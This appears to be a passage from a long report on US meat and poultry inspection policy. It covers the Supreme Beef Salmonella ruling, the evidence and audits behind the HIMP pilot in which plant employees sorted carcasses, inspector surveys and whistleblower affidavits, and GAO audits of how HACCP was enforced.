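Supreme Beef was well over the limit, with 47 percent of its samples positive in the first set and 20.8 percent in the second (Higginbotham 2001, *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Dept. of Agriculture*). The company appealed, saying that its own tests on parallel samples in the second set had found only 7.5 percent positive, but FSIS rejected the appeal. FSIS agreed to postpone the third set because the company had promised to install a supply of very hot water on its trimming lines, then changed its mind on learning that the company was only considering it. In October 1999,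 with the third set going badly, FSIS announced that it would suspend inspection. The company sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave, and the district court kept the plant open.

The drop from 47 to 20.8 percent might mean that the threat of closure was working or that the company had bought cleaner beef for a few months, and the appeal depended on this ambiguity.

USDA relied on a clause in the meat act that treats meat as adulterated if a plant prepares it under insanitary conditions "whereby it may have been rendered injurious to health". Higginbotham emphasized the word "rendered", which he read to mean that the harm must occur while the plant is handling the meat, so the clause cannot cover contamination already present when the meat arrived. Supreme Beef had always maintained that its *Salmonella* came in with the beef trimmings it bought, and USDA did not dispute this. FSIS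 tested only the finished product, not the incoming meat, so a failure could not show that the plant had made the contamination worse.

USDA answered that grinding, which happens inside the plant, spreads *Salmonella* from infected meat to clean meat. The court replied that *Salmonella* did not make raw beef legally adulterated, because ordinary cooking kills the bacterium. USDA accepted that point, and its inspectors routinely passed beef containing *Salmonella*. The court reasoned that if the bacterium did not make meat legally injurious, spreading it could not do so either.

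USDA also described the test as a proxy for how well a plant controlled dangerous bacteria in general. Higginbotham was sceptical, since FSIS had written in 1996 that it wanted to reduce *Salmonella* itself. He objected that the standard also measured the quality of the meat a grinder bought, which USDA had no power to regulate under the clause, but he did not rule out using tests of the finished product as evidence about conditions in a plant. The court affirmed the decision against USDA in December 2001. By then Supreme Beef was in liquidation, and a trade body, the National Meat Association, had joined the case so that it could continue.

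The argument is a respectable reading of one word in an old statute, but its effect on HACCP was awkward. Grinders do not cook the meat, and FSIS had pointed out that they cannot use the treatments that slaughterhouses apply to the surface of whole carcasses, so choosing clean suppliers may be their most important control. Under HACCP, a company is supposed to consider hazards in its raw materials, but after the ruling USDA could not use this standard to punish a grinder for choosing suppliers badly.

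The court left USDA some options. It accepted that a regulator could require treatment inside a plant, as the Food and Drug Administration had done when it made fish smokers heat their fish to stop botulism bacteria from growing. It also observed that the *Salmonella* standard did not compare incoming with outgoing meat. This suggests that a test making that comparison would have had a better chance in court, although *Salmonella*'s legal status would still have been a problem.

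FSIS kept testing grinders. Elsa Murano, the under secretary for food safety, said in January 2002 that the results would be one way to check whether a plant's HACCP plan and sanitation procedures were working, along with reviewing records and watching employees. FSIS also still had *Salmonella* standards for slaughter plants. But three failed test sets no longer closed a grinder automatically. To act against a grinder, FSIS would have to show that something was wrong with the plant's conditions or its plan, which made enforcement depend more on inspectors' judgement of the company's own system.

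## The pilot that let plant employees sort carcasses

FSIS set up HIMP to find out whether meat would stay at least as safe and clean if plant employees sorted the carcasses and fewer federal inspectors checked the results. GAO audited the pilot in December 2001 and supported the general idea, but concluded that the test's design was too weak to answer the question. Visible faeces had not increased at any of the eleven chicken plants with before-and-after data, but *Salmonella* had increased at five of them for unknown reasons.

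### How FSIS set up the test

FSIS asked for volunteers among plants that slaughter young, healthy animals. Sixteen chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants completed the first round of measurements, and no cattle plant volunteered. Managers told GAO they wanted better control of their lines and higher output.

A nonprofit contractor, the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), measured each plant under traditional inspection between 1998 and 2000. RTI measured again after employees had practised their new work. On each visit, its veterinarians examined about 2,000 randomly chosen carcasses that had already passed inspection and recorded the defects that inspection had missed. Over six weeks, RTI also took 300 samples per plant to test for *Salmonella* and generic *E. coli*.

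FSIS grouped the visible defects into seven categories, two for safety (faeces, and signs of infections such as septicaemia) and five for quality (such as bruises and leftover feathers). For each quality category, FSIS ranked the sixteen baseline results and made the 12th the standard, so four plants would have to improve to meet it. Some of these limits were lenient. The one for feathers and oil glands allowed them on up to 80 percent of a plant's birds. FSIS set both safety limits at zero, although the 12th-ranked plants had infections on 0.05 percent of birds and faeces on 1.5 percent.

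Five of the chicken plants, two of the hog plants and all the turkey plants left before the second round. Some managers blamed the lawsuit, which had made the pilot's future uncertain. RTI's second set of hog data was not ready in time, so GAO could analyse only the eleven chicken plants. At the fourteen remaining plants, the number of federal inspectors on the slaughter floor fell 22 percent, from 259 to 202.

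### What changed at the eleven plants

None of the eleven plants met all seven standards after the change. Ten met the zero limit for infections, but only one met the zero limit for faeces. The faeces result is less bad than it sounds, because most of the plants had also failed that standard under traditional inspection, and a zero limit is hard to meet in a large sample. If a single soiled bird counts as a failure, a plant with one soiled bird in every thousand would fail about 86 percent of the time in a sample of 2,000.

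GAO's comparison of each plant with its own earlier results is more informative.

| Measure | Plants that got better | No change | Plants that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible faeces | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Infections such as septicaemia | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Generic *E. coli* | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| *Salmonella* | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Animal diseases such as inflamed air sacs | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Bruises and sores | 5 | 3 | 3 |
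| Undigested food on the carcass | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Feathers and oil glands | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Leftover digestive tissue | 4 | 1 | 6 |

These figures show no sign that employees let through more visibly dangerous birds than inspectors had. Performance fell mostly on quality defects such as feathers, which is a little surprising because customers can see them. FSIS officials pointed out that workers can still remove such defects after the carcass leaves the slaughter line. The *Salmonella* result is more worrying but harder to connect to the sorters, because they can't see the bacteria.

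Federal inspectors also collected data at ten of these plants, over a longer period and with much larger samples. By their count, seven plants met six of the seven standards. No plant was completely free of faecal contamination, but the rate was below 1.5 percent at all ten. FSIS officials could not fully explain why their figures were better than RTI's and agreed that some of the differences needed investigation.

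The inspectors' data also cover the months before and after FSIS put an inspector back on each line. If that inspector was catching many soiled birds, faecal contamination should have fallen. It fell at one plant and stayed the same at nine. But GAO counted any change smaller than half a percentage point as no change. On a line handling 43,000 birds a shift, half a point is 215 birds, so the inspector could have made a useful difference that didn't show up in this comparison.

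### Why the results are hard to interpret

FSIS did not measure a control group of similar plants that stayed under traditional inspection over the same period. It called the pilot a classic before-and-after experiment. Mandatory HACCP and the government's *Salmonella* standards were reaching chicken plants at the same time, so plants outside the pilot may have been getting cleaner too. FSIS told GAO that it would have been unfair to refuse volunteers the new system. GAO replied that the five chicken plants that left the pilot after the baseline measurements could have served as a comparison group.

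FSIS also turned down a better experiment. Managers of two large plants with several slaughter lines offered to run half their lines under each system, which would have compared inspectors and employees in the same building and season. FSIS said two systems in one plant would be too difficult to manage, and both plants withdrew.

All the plants were volunteers, and volunteers may be better run than average. The eleven were all in the South and made up about 6 percent of the country's young-chicken plants. GAO estimated that FSIS would have needed a random sample of 125 of the 186 plants to generalize to the whole industry. That is a demanding standard, and FSIS could not compel plants to take part. But it could have randomly assigned its sixteen volunteers to the two systems, which would have given much better evidence about the effect of the change, even though the results would not have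 represented the industry.

The bacterial samples covered only six weeks at each plant on each visit. *Salmonella* varies with the season, so a plant could seem to get worse only because RTI sampled it first when *Salmonella* was less common and again when it was more common. FSIS answered that the plants taken together covered enough of the year. GAO noted that nobody had sampled any plant from January to April.

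Most managers also told GAO that they had changed their lines after the baseline, adding brushes, water washes and antimicrobial rinses. Such rinses usually reduce bacteria, so they could have hidden any harm from the new sorting arrangements. FSIS kept no record of which plants had made which changes.

FSIS defended this by saying it was testing a whole system, including whatever improvements plants made, and was not comparing employees with inspectors. That is reasonable if joining the pilot caused the improvements. But plants could install a rinse under traditional inspection too, and the only change FSIS required of volunteers was that employees take over the inspectors' sorting. Without a control group, FSIS could not tell how much of any improvement would have happened anyway.

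### Training the sorters

FSIS did not require training for the employees who took over from its inspectors. Each plant decided for itself, and managers reported 4 to 80 hours in the classroom and 8 to 160 hours on the job. Nine plants made employees pass a test first.

In Australia, company inspectors needed about 600 hours of formal training, had to pass an examination, and worked under a state licence that they could lose for poor performance. Australia had also paired each of three trial plants with a similar control plant nearby that kept government inspectors. According to the Australian inspection service, the trial plants did at least as well. In Canada, government inspectors trained company trainers, who then taught the sorters. Sorters had to pass three 15-minute tests on moving lines and renew their accreditation every six months.

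So the foreign programmes are weak evidence for the American one. They suggest that trained and licensed employees can do this work, but an American plant could put someone on the line after four hours of classroom training.

GAO recommended that USDA develop a training and certification programme with the industry and allow only certified employees to sort carcasses. In her January 2002 speech, Murano promised to propose mandatory training. GAO later marked its recommendation as implemented because USDA had developed a programme. Yet in 2013 FSIS officials told GAO that pilot plants did not have to train their sorters, partly because federal inspectors watched the line and could make the plant correct problems. All eleven interest groups that GAO consulted that year, including the chicken and turkey industry associations, said that training was neither required nor standardized.

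### More faeces or more checking?

The most alarming figures in GAO's 2001 report are counts of the noncompliance records that inspectors wrote for faecal contamination. GAO compared the year before each plant joined the pilot with up to a year afterwards, and the number of records rose sharply at several plants. At one, inspectors wrote 469 in ten months, or slightly more than two per working day if the plant ran five days a week.

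FSIS said inspectors were finding more because they were checking 80 carcasses per line per shift instead of 20. Suppose 1.5 percent of birds are soiled, as at the 12th-ranked baseline plant, and soiled birds turn up at random. The chance that 20 birds are all clean is 0.985 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 74 percent, which leaves a 26 percent chance of finding at least one soiled bird. With 80 birds, that chance rises to 70 percent even though the plant is no dirtier.

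| Share of birds soiled | Chance of finding at least one in 20 | Chance of finding at least one in 80 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 33% | 3.5 times |
| 1.5% | 26% | 70% | 2.7 times |
| 5% | 64% | 98% | 1.5 times |

How much the extra scheduled checks increase the number of records depends on how inspectors write records, since one record can cover several violations. If inspectors write one record per line per shift when they find any soiled bird, a plant where 1.5 percent of birds are soiled should have 2.7 times as many records as before. If they write one for each failed ten-bird check, it should have four times as many. The extra checks alone cannot explain more than a fourfold rise if inspectors had been making all the earlier scheduled checks.

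A plant whose records tripled or quadrupled may therefore have been no dirtier than before. At some plants, the number of records did not double. This suggests that their birds had become cleaner, unless so many birds were soiled that nearly every shift had already failed.

One plant's records rose more than twentyfold. Making four times as many checks would still leave at least a fivefold increase to explain. FSIS said that staff shortages had sometimes kept inspectors from completing the old checks, but this could explain the rest only if inspectors at that plant had examined an average of four birds per line per shift instead of 20. Inspectors also made unscheduled checks and had more time to write up what they found, which might explain some of the increase. The plant may also have got dirtier.

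RTI's carcass counts are a useful check because RTI examined about the same number of birds before and after. If the rate had risen fivefold from 1.5 percent, the expected count would have gone from 30 soiled birds in 2,000 to 150. RTI could hardly have missed that, and it found no plant significantly worse. But its second round began in September 2000, a year after the first plants had switched, and lasted only five or six weeks at each plant, so it could easily have missed a few bad months.

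FSIS should have investigated a plant like this before expanding the pilot. GAO found that FSIS had taken further action over repeated failures only twice, and had not decided how many failures would be too many. In Canada, a plant that failed to meet the national standards lost its licence to use the new system.

### The 2002 outside review

FSIS then paid four professors, three specialists in poultry or food microbiology and one in biostatistics, to review the chicken data. In *Review of the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project*, Hargis, Curtis and colleagues (2002) viewed the pilot much more favourably than GAO had, and judged its design valid for a field study. At the eleven plants, the average score for infections had fallen 18-fold and the score for faeces almost fivefold, but scores for three quality defects had worsened by 10 to 44 percent.

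But the share of samples with *Salmonella* had doubled, from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. The reviewers could not think of anything in the pilot that would cause this and suspected the season or chance. They pointed to newer FSIS data from 21 pilot and 21 traditional plants, sampled over at least 51 working days. *Salmonella* was found in 8.2 percent of the pilot samples and 8.0 percent of the traditional ones. If those figures are typical, the 4.6 percent baseline may have been unusually low.

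This is better evidence than the before-and-after figures, but it is not conclusive. The reviewers did not know how FSIS had chosen the 42 plants. If FSIS took 51 samples from each, the true difference could still have been about two percentage points in either direction. Hargis and colleagues concluded that the pilot was not increasing *Salmonella* contamination but that there was no evidence it was reducing contamination either, a modest result for a reform that FSIS was promoting as a way to make food safer.

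The reviewers called GAO's criticisms confusing and sometimes contradictory. They argued that the pilot was right to include new rinses and other improvements, because HACCP plants are supposed to keep adding them. They also thought, reasonably, that the plants' location mattered little, because the states involved produced about 80 percent of American chicken and most plants work similarly. But they listed several of the same flaws as GAO, including a gap of about two years between the two rounds, during which many other things changed. They agreed that splitting flocks between two systems in the same plant would have produced valuable data, though they doubted that the traditional lines could have stayed unchanged for long.

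### Ten years later

The pilot was still running in August 2007, when it included 20 of the roughly 224 federally inspected young-chicken plants (Lange, 2007, *Public Health Lessons from HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project*). FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP)* (2011) finally compared the pilot plants with a sizeable outside group, 64 traditional plants with similar locations, line speeds and production. It concluded that inspection based on the pilot would be at least as good for safety and quality as the existing system. FSIS then used the evaluation to support its 2012 proposal for a new poultry inspection system.

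GAO reviewed the evaluation in 2013 and again found the evidence too weak. FSIS had reported significantly less *Salmonella* in the pilot plants from 2006 to 2008, but there was no significant difference in 2009 or 2010. The number of samples had fallen from 4,961 in 2006 to 1,817 in 2010, which made a real difference harder to detect. The mix of plants also changed from year to year, and FSIS could not tell GAO how many plants each year's figures covered. Even from 2006 to 2008, something other than the pilot might have kept *Salmonella* down.

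FSIS also had more than ten years of records on visible defects at the pilot plants but analysed only about four years of them, from the beginning and end of the period. The rest were on paper forms at individual plants, and officials said that compiling them would take too much work. The other years might not have changed the conclusion, but FSIS had promised a thorough evaluation when it announced the pilot.

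FSIS never evaluated the turkey pilot because only five plants were taking part. The proposed rule covered turkeys anyway. FSIS said that plants slaughter chickens and turkeys in similar ways, although it tests them differently for bacteria, rinsing whole chickens but only swabbing parts of turkeys. USDA answered that a separate risk assessment had used *Salmonella* data from 65 turkey plants. That is a fair point about the evidence for the rule, but most of those plants had never tried the new system.

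The economic case for the rule also relied on the pilot. To estimate what it would cost plants to convert, FSIS applied the results of a 2001 survey of twelve chicken plants to all 335 young-chicken and turkey plants, without telling the public how old the survey was.

Some of the groups that GAO interviewed criticized the design because a pilot plant could place its control point for faeces after the federal inspector on the line. The inspector could then no longer cite the plant for a soiled bird, because the plant had not yet had its chance to clean it. USDA replied that inspectors on traditional lines did not write noncompliance records for such birds either, but let them go on for cleaning, and that nobody on the line inspected them again afterwards. It said that the inspectors who moved around the pilot plants had more opportunities to catch violations. Those inspectors' random checks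 are especially important because they may be the only federal check after the plant has finished cleaning.

### USDA's reply

In 2013, USDA accepted GAO's two recommendations to disclose the limits of its information and collect better data on hogs. But Elisabeth Hagen, the under secretary for food safety, said USDA would not withdraw the poultry rule, according to The Hagstrom Report's *USDA will not withdraw poultry rule despite GAO criticism*. She said the rule was based on more than the pilot and was needed to reverse the trend in *Salmonella*.

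Government Executive's *USDA* (2013) quotes the main figures that Alfred Almanza, the head of FSIS, used to defend the rule. Faeces appeared about half as often in pilot plants as elsewhere, and the *Salmonella* rate was 20 percent lower. These figures are encouraging but have the weaknesses that GAO had just described. The proposed rule had estimated that the new system would prevent 1,540 to 10,547 illnesses. That range did not support USDA's promise to prevent at least 5,000 a year, although FSIS was revising the estimate. GAO could not check the range because FSIS had not explained many of the assumptions behind it.

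USDA also objected to GAO's statement that the pilot was meant to use inspectors more effectively, saying that its thinking had since moved toward public health. GAO replied that officials could not produce any document defining the purpose and had pointed GAO to public notices, which still mentioned the efficient use of resources. The purpose affects how the pilot should be judged. The evidence is fairly favourable if the aim was to save inspectors' time without making food less safe, but after fifteen years FSIS had much less evidence that the pilot reduced illness.

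### The hog plants

There was even less evidence from hogs, because only five plants took part. In May 2013 USDA's Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, found that FSIS had not overseen the hog pilot adequately and had not critically assessed whether it made food measurably safer at each plant. Three of the ten hog plants with the most noncompliance records in fiscal years 2008 to 2011 were in the pilot. One of them had the most of any plant in the country, nearly 50 percent more than the next.

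These numbers are striking for five plants out of more than 600, but like the chicken records, they don't account for how many checks inspectors did. Meat+Poultry's *FSIS does not deter repeat FMIA violators* describes the five as large plants, and inspectors have more to check and write up at large plants. Food Safety News' *Food Safety at Hog HIMP Plants on Par with Other Inspection Systems* reports that inspectors in the hog pilot also did about 1.4 times as many checks away from the line as those at comparison plants. Judging whether the pilot plants were worse would require the number of violations per check.

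The auditors found serious problems under traditional inspection too. USDA OIG (2013) reported that at 8 of the 30 hog plants its staff visited, inspectors did not always examine internal organs as FSIS required, or failed to act against plants that broke safety rules. Inspectors nationwide wrote 44,128 noncompliance records at 616 hog plants, but FSIS suspended only 28 of the plants, according to Food Safety News' *Too Many Repeat Violators in Hog Slaughter, IG Report Says*. Traditional inspection was a weaker standard of comparison than its defenders assumed, but the pilot also relied on FSIS to punish repeated violations.

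FSIS published its own assessment, *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs*, in November 2014. It compared the five pilot plants with 21 others and found no reason to end the pilot. The pilot plants had nine cases of illegal drug or chemical residues, about two per plant, while the comparison plants had 115, or five to six per plant. The difference may have more to do with the farms that supplied the pigs, or with how many samples inspectors took, than with who sorted the carcasses.

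The hog pilot had been running for well over a decade when an FSIS spokesperson told Food Safety News that safety at the pilot plants was "on par" with other plants. The spokesperson said the agency would need more analysis, including a risk assessment, to determine how the pilot affected illness and whether more plants could adopt the system.

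## What inspectors and campaigners reported from the plants

In 2001, most federal inspectors who worked in the pilot told GAO that meat was at least as safe as under traditional inspection. But in 2015, four inspectors from hog plants in the pilot said in affidavits that plant employees were missing diseased and dirty carcasses. Campaign groups had by then published a survey and a count of violations that were consistent with the affidavits.

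### GAO's staff survey

GAO sent a questionnaire to every inspector and veterinarian it could identify at the pilot plants. It first tested the questions on ten of them and, after they proved to find the subject highly sensitive, guaranteed anonymity. Union and USDA officials commented on the draft. Of the 225 people who received the questionnaire, 210 (93 percent) replied.

| Topic | Replies |
|---|---|
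| Product safety | 71% same or better in the pilot, 24% better under traditional inspection, 5% unsure |
| Product quality | 57% same or better in the pilot, 39% better under traditional inspection, 5% unsure |
| Line speed, for safety | 59% too fast, 39% about right, 2% unable to say |
| Pilot before and after the court ruling, for safety | 57% better after, 27% better before, 8% the same, 8% no opinion |
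| Plants' training of sorters | 15% helped greatly, 51% helped to some extent, 28% helped little or not at all, 6% unable to say |
| Should FSIS develop a standard curriculum for plant employees? | 67% yes, 17% no, 15% neutral, 2% unable to say |
| Should FSIS develop testing and certification for them? | 64% yes, 18% no, 16% neutral, 1% unable to say |

Even if all 15 people who didn't reply had preferred traditional inspection, about 66 percent would still have rated the pilot as equal or better on safety. But the 71 percent combines "same" with "better", so it shows that most staff saw no loss of safety, but not that most saw an improvement.

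At least 30 percent of respondents must have thought both that safety had held up and that the lines were too fast. These views are compatible because GAO did not ask respondents to compare the pilot's line speeds with traditional ones, and an inspector could think the lines were too fast under either system.

By the time of the survey, the union's lawsuit had also forced FSIS to put a federal inspector back on every line. More than twice as many respondents preferred this version as preferred the original, so their support for the pilot should not count as support for leaving carcass inspection to company employees alone.

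In written comments, sixty-two inspectors said the work was physically easier because they no longer repeated the same hand movements all day. Thirty said that FSIS was not properly enforcing the zero limit for faeces, especially since the carcass inspector saw only the back of each bird. Seven suggested a mirror or something similar.

Campaigners used GAO's report selectively. GAO had concluded that the data could not settle whether removing inspectors let more unsafe meat through, but Public Citizen's *Industry-Led Meat Inspection Program Sends Dirty Meat to Market* (2002) said GAO had found that it did. It also left out the staff survey. In the same release, Delmer Jones, the president of the inspectors' union, put more strongly what the thirty inspectors had told GAO, comparing the plants to a car wash that leaves the outside shiny while nobody looks at the inside.

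### The campaigners' survey

The Government Accountability Project (GAP) and Public Citizen published their own survey, *Is America's Meat Fit to Eat*, in September 2000. It covered HACCP plants in general, of which fewer than thirty were in the pilot. GAP based the 114 questions on whistleblowers' reports. In mid-1999 it sent the survey to the union's regional presidents to pass on to about 2,340 inspectors, and it received 451 usable replies, about 19 percent.

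The covering letter urged inspectors to help "paint a very clear picture for the American public" of what HACCP had meant. Some regional presidents added that replies would help show how important inspectors' jobs were. Response rates varied widely by region, with 39 usable replies from 57 inspectors in the Southwest but 16 from 450 in the Mid-Atlantic. GAP and Public Citizen did not claim that the respondents were representative, and acknowledged that some may have hoped to save inspectors' jobs.

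ABC News' *USDA Meat Inspection System Poor* (2000) wrongly described the 451 inspectors who replied as working at 92 percent of the country's meat-processing plants. That figure was the share of the meat supply overseen by all of the roughly 3,850 HACCP inspectors, most of whom had not replied.

When asked whether HACCP had improved food safety, 62 percent of respondents said it had made things worse, 12 percent saw little change, 8 percent said it had made things better, and 19 percent could not tell. Because of how GAP recruited respondents, we can infer little from these percentages about inspectors as a whole. The reports of particular events are more useful. As GAP and Public Citizen argued, some of these events should almost never happen, so even a few dozen accurate reports would matter.

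Eighty-four inspectors said they had let faeces they saw continue down the line, and 36 of them said this happened daily. The faeces did not necessarily reach shoppers, because under HACCP the plant was supposed to get the first chance to remove it. But two-thirds of the inspectors who were allowed to check whether the plant had removed it said they had no time to do so.

Many inspectors also doubted the companies' records. Of those who had seen contamination, 47 percent said they later found it in the plant's own paperwork a quarter of the time or less, and 9 percent said they always did. Some described ways to skew a test for generic *E. coli*. One wrote that employees turned up the chlorine spray and took the sample just after the bird had passed through it. The laboratory result could then be accurate for that bird but misleading about the rest of the line.

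Plant employees had little protection if they objected. In the survey, 87 percent of inspectors said employees had secretly asked the government for help because they feared their supervisors. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Virginia denied job protection to a quality control inspector whom a poultry company had fired on suspicion of telling government inspectors about contamination. FSIS had said in 1996 that it had no power to protect such workers.

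About 82 percent of respondents favoured HACCP as an addition to continuous inspection, while 8 percent would accept it as a replacement.

### Food & Water Watch's count of violations

The consumer group Food & Water Watch used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more than 5,000 pages of inspection records from 14 poultry plants in the pilot. ENEWSPF's *Privatized Meat Inspection Experiment Jeopardizes Food Safety* (2015) reports the group's results. Inspectors on the first shift wrote 229 noncompliance records between March and August 2011, and 208 of them were for visible faeces that employees had missed.

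That averages about 15 records for faeces per plant in six months. If each plant ran one line five days a week and an inspector checked 80 birds a shift, inspectors made about one record for every 700 birds checked, or 0.14 percent. The rate would be lower at plants with several lines, and higher if inspectors checked fewer birds or put several soiled birds in one record.

This is close to the average of 0.1 percent for faeces at 21 pilot plants given in FSIS's *HIMP Redesign Achievement of Performance Standards Young Chicken Plants*. FSIS compares that average with 1.5 percent under traditional inspection, but the comparison favours the pilot because 1.5 percent was the 12th-ranked baseline plant's result, not an average. Still, the 208 records are not evidence that faeces had become more common. On a line of 43,000 birds a shift, even 0.1 percent would be 43 soiled birds, so both sides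 could cite much the same rate as evidence of success or scandal.

Food & Water Watch also reported that employees missed feathers, oil glands and similar defects on average on 64 percent of sampled chickens and 87 percent of turkeys. The chicken figure was still within the 80 percent limit that FSIS had derived from traditional inspection.

According to one record in the collection, an inspector found about a foot and a half of intestine, with faeces in it, wrapped around the paddles of a machine that chills chicken necks. Checks of whole carcasses would not have found this.

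Food & Water Watch (2018) later made a better comparison for hogs, using records it obtained from the five pilot plants and five traditional plants of similar size, covering January 2012 to November 2016. It found significant violations in the pilot plants, including faecal contamination and failure to remove diseased carcasses. On its website, the group reports that the pilot plants had both more violations and higher violation rates for faeces, gut contents and milk. With only five plants in each group, one or two bad ones could account for much of the difference.

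### The four hog inspectors

GAP released affidavits from four inspectors, three of whom withheld their names, on 30 January 2015. All four had worked at plants that Hormel Foods owned or that slaughtered hogs for it. The Food Integrity Campaign's *Inspectors Warn Against USDA's High-Speed Hog Inspection Program* (2015) and The New Republic's *Whistleblower USDA Food Inspectors on Hormel's Pork Plants* quote their main allegations.

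- The first inspector had often watched company employees miss abscesses, lesions and faeces, and thought there were too few people watching the line at its new speed.
- The second had expected the pilot to improve safety. This inspector described poorly trained employees, more hair, toenails and bladder stems on carcasses, and relaxed standards for bile, bruises and scabs. The pilot stopped working, in this inspector's view, once USDA could no longer make employees correct problems.
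- The third said the company threatened to fire employees who condemned too many carcasses. Supervisors had condemned carcasses put back into production, harassed inspectors who reported violations, and falsified records. This inspector was also "almost certain" that the plant regularly sold meat from animals with tuberculosis.
- Joe Ferguson, an inspector for 23 years, had retired the previous September from a plant in Austin, Minnesota. He said he would not eat the company's products and opposed extending the pilot to other plants.

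Ferguson also complained that inspectors could no longer stop the line to have bile, hair or signs of chronic pleurisy removed. He said they could stop it only for food safety, "and even then we get yelled at" (Food Safety News, *USDA Inspectors Condemn Hog Plant HIMP Model*). The first inspector said the line had sped up from about 1,100 to 1,300 hogs an hour, which leaves 2.8 seconds per hog. *Whistleblower Report Attacks USDA Pilot at Hormel Plants* (Purdy, 2015) reported Ferguson's account of a cut from seven line inspectors to three. These details are plausible, since a Washington Post account reprinted by Common Dreams (2015) gave the same staffing numbers and a USDA estimate that pilot plants processed roughly 120 extra hogs an hour on average.

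The affidavits mix what the inspectors saw with what they inferred. The third inspector claimed to have witnessed the manipulation of records and staff, which investigators could have checked. The claim about tuberculosis is a guess about what employees had missed, and no laboratory result supported it.

Hormel responded by defending the pilot's benefits, according to Just Food's *Hormel points to benefits of pork plant inspection pilot*. FSIS had already given its "on par" assurance in November 2014. A month later its deputy administrator, Philip Derfler, wrote in the New York Times that dire predictions about the agency's direction were "without basis". He was answering an article by a critic of Hormel who later wrote The New Republic's account. Both FSIS statements came before the specific allegations, so neither could address them.

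The affidavits also expose a weakness in FSIS's main evidence, an evaluation based on what its inspectors had found in the plants. If a company hid problems from inspectors, or made them reluctant to report violations, its plants would look better than they were. That does not prove the evaluation wrong, but FSIS could not answer a claim that someone had tampered with the records by repeating the evaluation's averages.

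### Jobs, money and line speed

FSIS had long accused whistleblowing inspectors of merely protecting their jobs, according to Public Citizen's *GAO Report Confirms Criticisms of Meat Inspection System*. USDA did expect that extending the pilot to all poultry plants would eliminate more than 800 inspector positions and save $90 million over three years. ENEWSPF also puts the industry's expected savings in production costs, mostly from faster lines, at $256.6 million. So the union, the companies and USDA all had a stake in how the pilot was judged.

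The union's interest in jobs does not fully explain its opposition. A former inspector who evaluated the pilot for the union wrote in Food Safety News that when FSIS asked for ideas in 1997, he helped draft the union's own plan for changing inspection. The plan moved government inspectors to the end of the line, where they could catch contamination from the machinery, increased testing of finished carcasses, and kept poultry lines at 70 to 91 birds a minute. By his account, FSIS dropped the speed limit and put sorters under managers whose job was to maximize production. He also placed union representatives in pilot plants to run their own tests, but his article gives no figures from those tests.

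The inspectors who answered GAO may have had reasons to like the pilot, since GAO noted that most inspectors at the pilot plants had received promotions. The mailing list would also have missed colleagues who left when the plants cut inspection staff. Ferguson, however, had already retired, so had no inspection job to protect.

### Why the survey and the affidavits can both be accurate

About 50 of GAO's 210 respondents thought traditional inspection was safer. Serious complaints from four inspectors are therefore consistent with a survey in which 71 percent were satisfied, especially if a few plants were much worse than the rest. The four worked at no more than three plants, all tied to Hormel, so their statements are better evidence about how one company ran its lines than about the pilot as a whole.

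The dates also matter, because GAO surveyed staff when the pilot was at most about two years old, and the affidavits came more than thirteen years later. Line speeds, managers and the quality of training could all have changed in between. The second hog inspector had started out hopeful and might well have given GAO a favourable answer in 2001.

Much of what the four described could also be true if safety was the "same or better." Hair, bile and bruises are mostly quality defects, and 39 percent of GAO's respondents thought quality was better under traditional inspection. Employees who missed abscesses were not necessarily worse than the inspectors they replaced, since USDA's auditors found that federal inspectors in traditional hog plants also skipped required examinations.

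The alleged threats and falsified records are harder to reconcile with a safe system. Sampling carcasses measures how many defects remain, but it can't detect a supervisor telling someone to put a condemned carcass back on the line. An inspector who saw this once could report it, but wouldn't know how often it happened elsewhere. To find out, FSIS would have needed to interview sorters privately and trace condemned carcasses at every pilot plant.

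## Audits of how USDA enforced HACCP in meat and poultry plants

Between 1999 and 2003, GAO and USDA's Office of Inspector General published four major audits of how FSIS enforced HACCP. They covered ordinary HACCP plants, unlike GAO's reports on the pilot. The auditors found that many plants had left hazards out of their plans and that inspectors were often unsure what they could do about the omissions. When inspectors wrote up violations, FSIS rarely kept a plant closed for long. The last of the four audits followed an outbreak from ConAgra ground beef, and similar questions came up after Boar's Head deli meat killed ten people in 2024.

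### Hazards left out of the plans

GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (1999) drew on visits to 32 of the roughly 2,600 plants then working under HACCP. All 57 HACCP plans the auditors saw followed the seven principles, but companies let them study only 28 in detail. In 13 of those 28, the company had dismissed at least one hazard as unlikely because the plant's ordinary good manufacturing practices already controlled it. FSIS had prohibited this reasoning since January 1998 because its inspectors had little oversight of anything outside the HACCP plan. FSIS told the plant to reassess its plan in only one of the 13 cases.

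The plants' reasoning had some basis. If a cooler always stays cold, bacteria are unlikely to multiply in it, and the federal advisory committee behind the seven principles had said that HACCP should rest on routine programmes of this kind. But one manager told GAO that his plant had moved several control points out of its HACCP plan because inspectors were finding too many violations at them. Another wanted to avoid the paperwork.

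GAO also telephoned a random sample of 161 inspectors who had recently finished HACCP training. About two-thirds thought the training had prepared them well, but only 13 percent correctly answered all three factual questions about their duties. One question was whether inspectors could act on contamination that a company had found through tests outside its HACCP plan. FSIS's technical centre said they could, but only 32 percent of the inspectors knew this, while 44 percent answered wrongly and 21 percent were uncertain.

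However, inspectors could not ask a plant to change its plan, even if they thought it needed changing. Paul Johnson, a leader of the inspectors' union, said in a Public Citizen release that inspectors had repeatedly asked for training in how to judge the plans. He said FSIS told them that this was not the government's role.

About half of the company managers GAO interviewed doubted the accuracy of inspectors' noncompliance records, and the appeals data give them some support. By September 1999, FSIS had decided 1,500 appeals in its tracking system and granted 449 of them, or 30 percent. Companies presumably appealed the weakest records, and the tracking data were incomplete, so the overall error rate was probably lower.

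GAO recommended that FSIS review every HACCP plan and give inspectors more training. USDA agreed and said it had formed a group of experts to review plans.

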